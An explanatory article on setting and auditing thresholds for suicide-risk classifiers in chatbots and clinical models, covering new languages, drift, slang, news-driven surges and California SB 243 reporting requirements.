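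Adding missing risk factors to a model gives it more information about people whose risk it previously missed. Removing race and ethnicity is less certain to improve it. In the diabetes study by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, the model without ethnicity underestimated Asian patients' risk and benefited them less. A company that ignored language when interpreting scores could similarly underestimate the risk of people who speak certain languages.

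These audits are far from universal in medicine. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none had evaluated fairness metrics.

### Adding a new language

A company shouldn't rely on a vendor's list of supported languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), developers of models that screen for harmful content report coverage of 17 languages in one case and 119 in another, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English. A safer order of work is:

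1. Agree on what counts as a true case, and have local experts collect examples of explicit, implicit and harmless messages.
2. Set a provisional banner threshold that flags about the same share of ordinary messages as in English. Leave responses that could harm people switched off.
3. Label random samples from every score band, including the lowest, and add messages that contain local idioms.
4. Check whether scores have shifted or separation is worse. If separation is worse, improve the classifier or try translation before adjusting the threshold.
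5. Calibrate the scores, borrowing data from similar languages if there are few cases.
6. Choose a threshold for each response from its costs, then check recall for the banner against the minimum and precision for anything more intrusive.
7. Hire enough reviewers who know the language to handle the expected number of flags.
8. Switch on human review, publish the results and set a date for the next test.

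The order matters because a company that calibrates before it looks for missed idioms may mistake poor recall for a low base rate.

### When to reset a threshold

The company should test its thresholds at least whenever it updates the classifier. It can keep a fixed set of labelled messages in each language and score them again before every release. If the scores of Swahili risk messages fall while English ones stay the same, an unchanged threshold will miss more at-risk people who write in Swahili.

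Problems can also appear as soon as a model goes into use. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* followed a hospital model that was miscalibrated for its first five months. The researchers used those months to correct the scores, and calibration improved over the next five. Haroz and colleagues found that the performance of both models they tested differed significantly from year to year.

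New slang is harder to detect because it lowers recall without changing much else. Users may invent a code word to avoid a banner, or a phrase that used to signal danger may become part of a harmless meme. A fixed test set includes neither change, so the company needs new random samples of unflagged messages and regular advice from young native speakers.

News events can change the base rate within hours. After a celebrity dies by suicide, many users who are not at risk will ask about the death, while others may become suicidal. Both will increase the number of flags. A system that always sends reviewers the same number of alerts would automatically raise its threshold, perhaps when more people need help. The company should plan for extra reviewers and keep the banner threshold where it is until people have read a sample of the new messages.

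### What California requires companies to publish

California's law on companion chatbots requires little of this to be public. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator has to publish details of its protocol for handling suicidal content on its website. Its annual report, which goes to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, has to contain three things:

- The number of times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year.
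- Its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users.
- Its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions with the user.

The office will post data from these reports online. Operators don't have to report recall, precision, thresholds or results by language. The report may include only the listed information, so an operator can't add its recall figures, although it could publish them on its own website.

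The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a system works. A company that made 100,000 referrals might have found nearly everyone at risk, or it might have flagged thousands of novelists and missed most of the Spanish speakers at risk. Lowering the threshold would raise the number whether or not the additional flags were right.

According to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required reporting a count of how often suicidal ideation occurred, regular third-party audits, and a public summary of the findings. The final law requires neither the audits nor the count.
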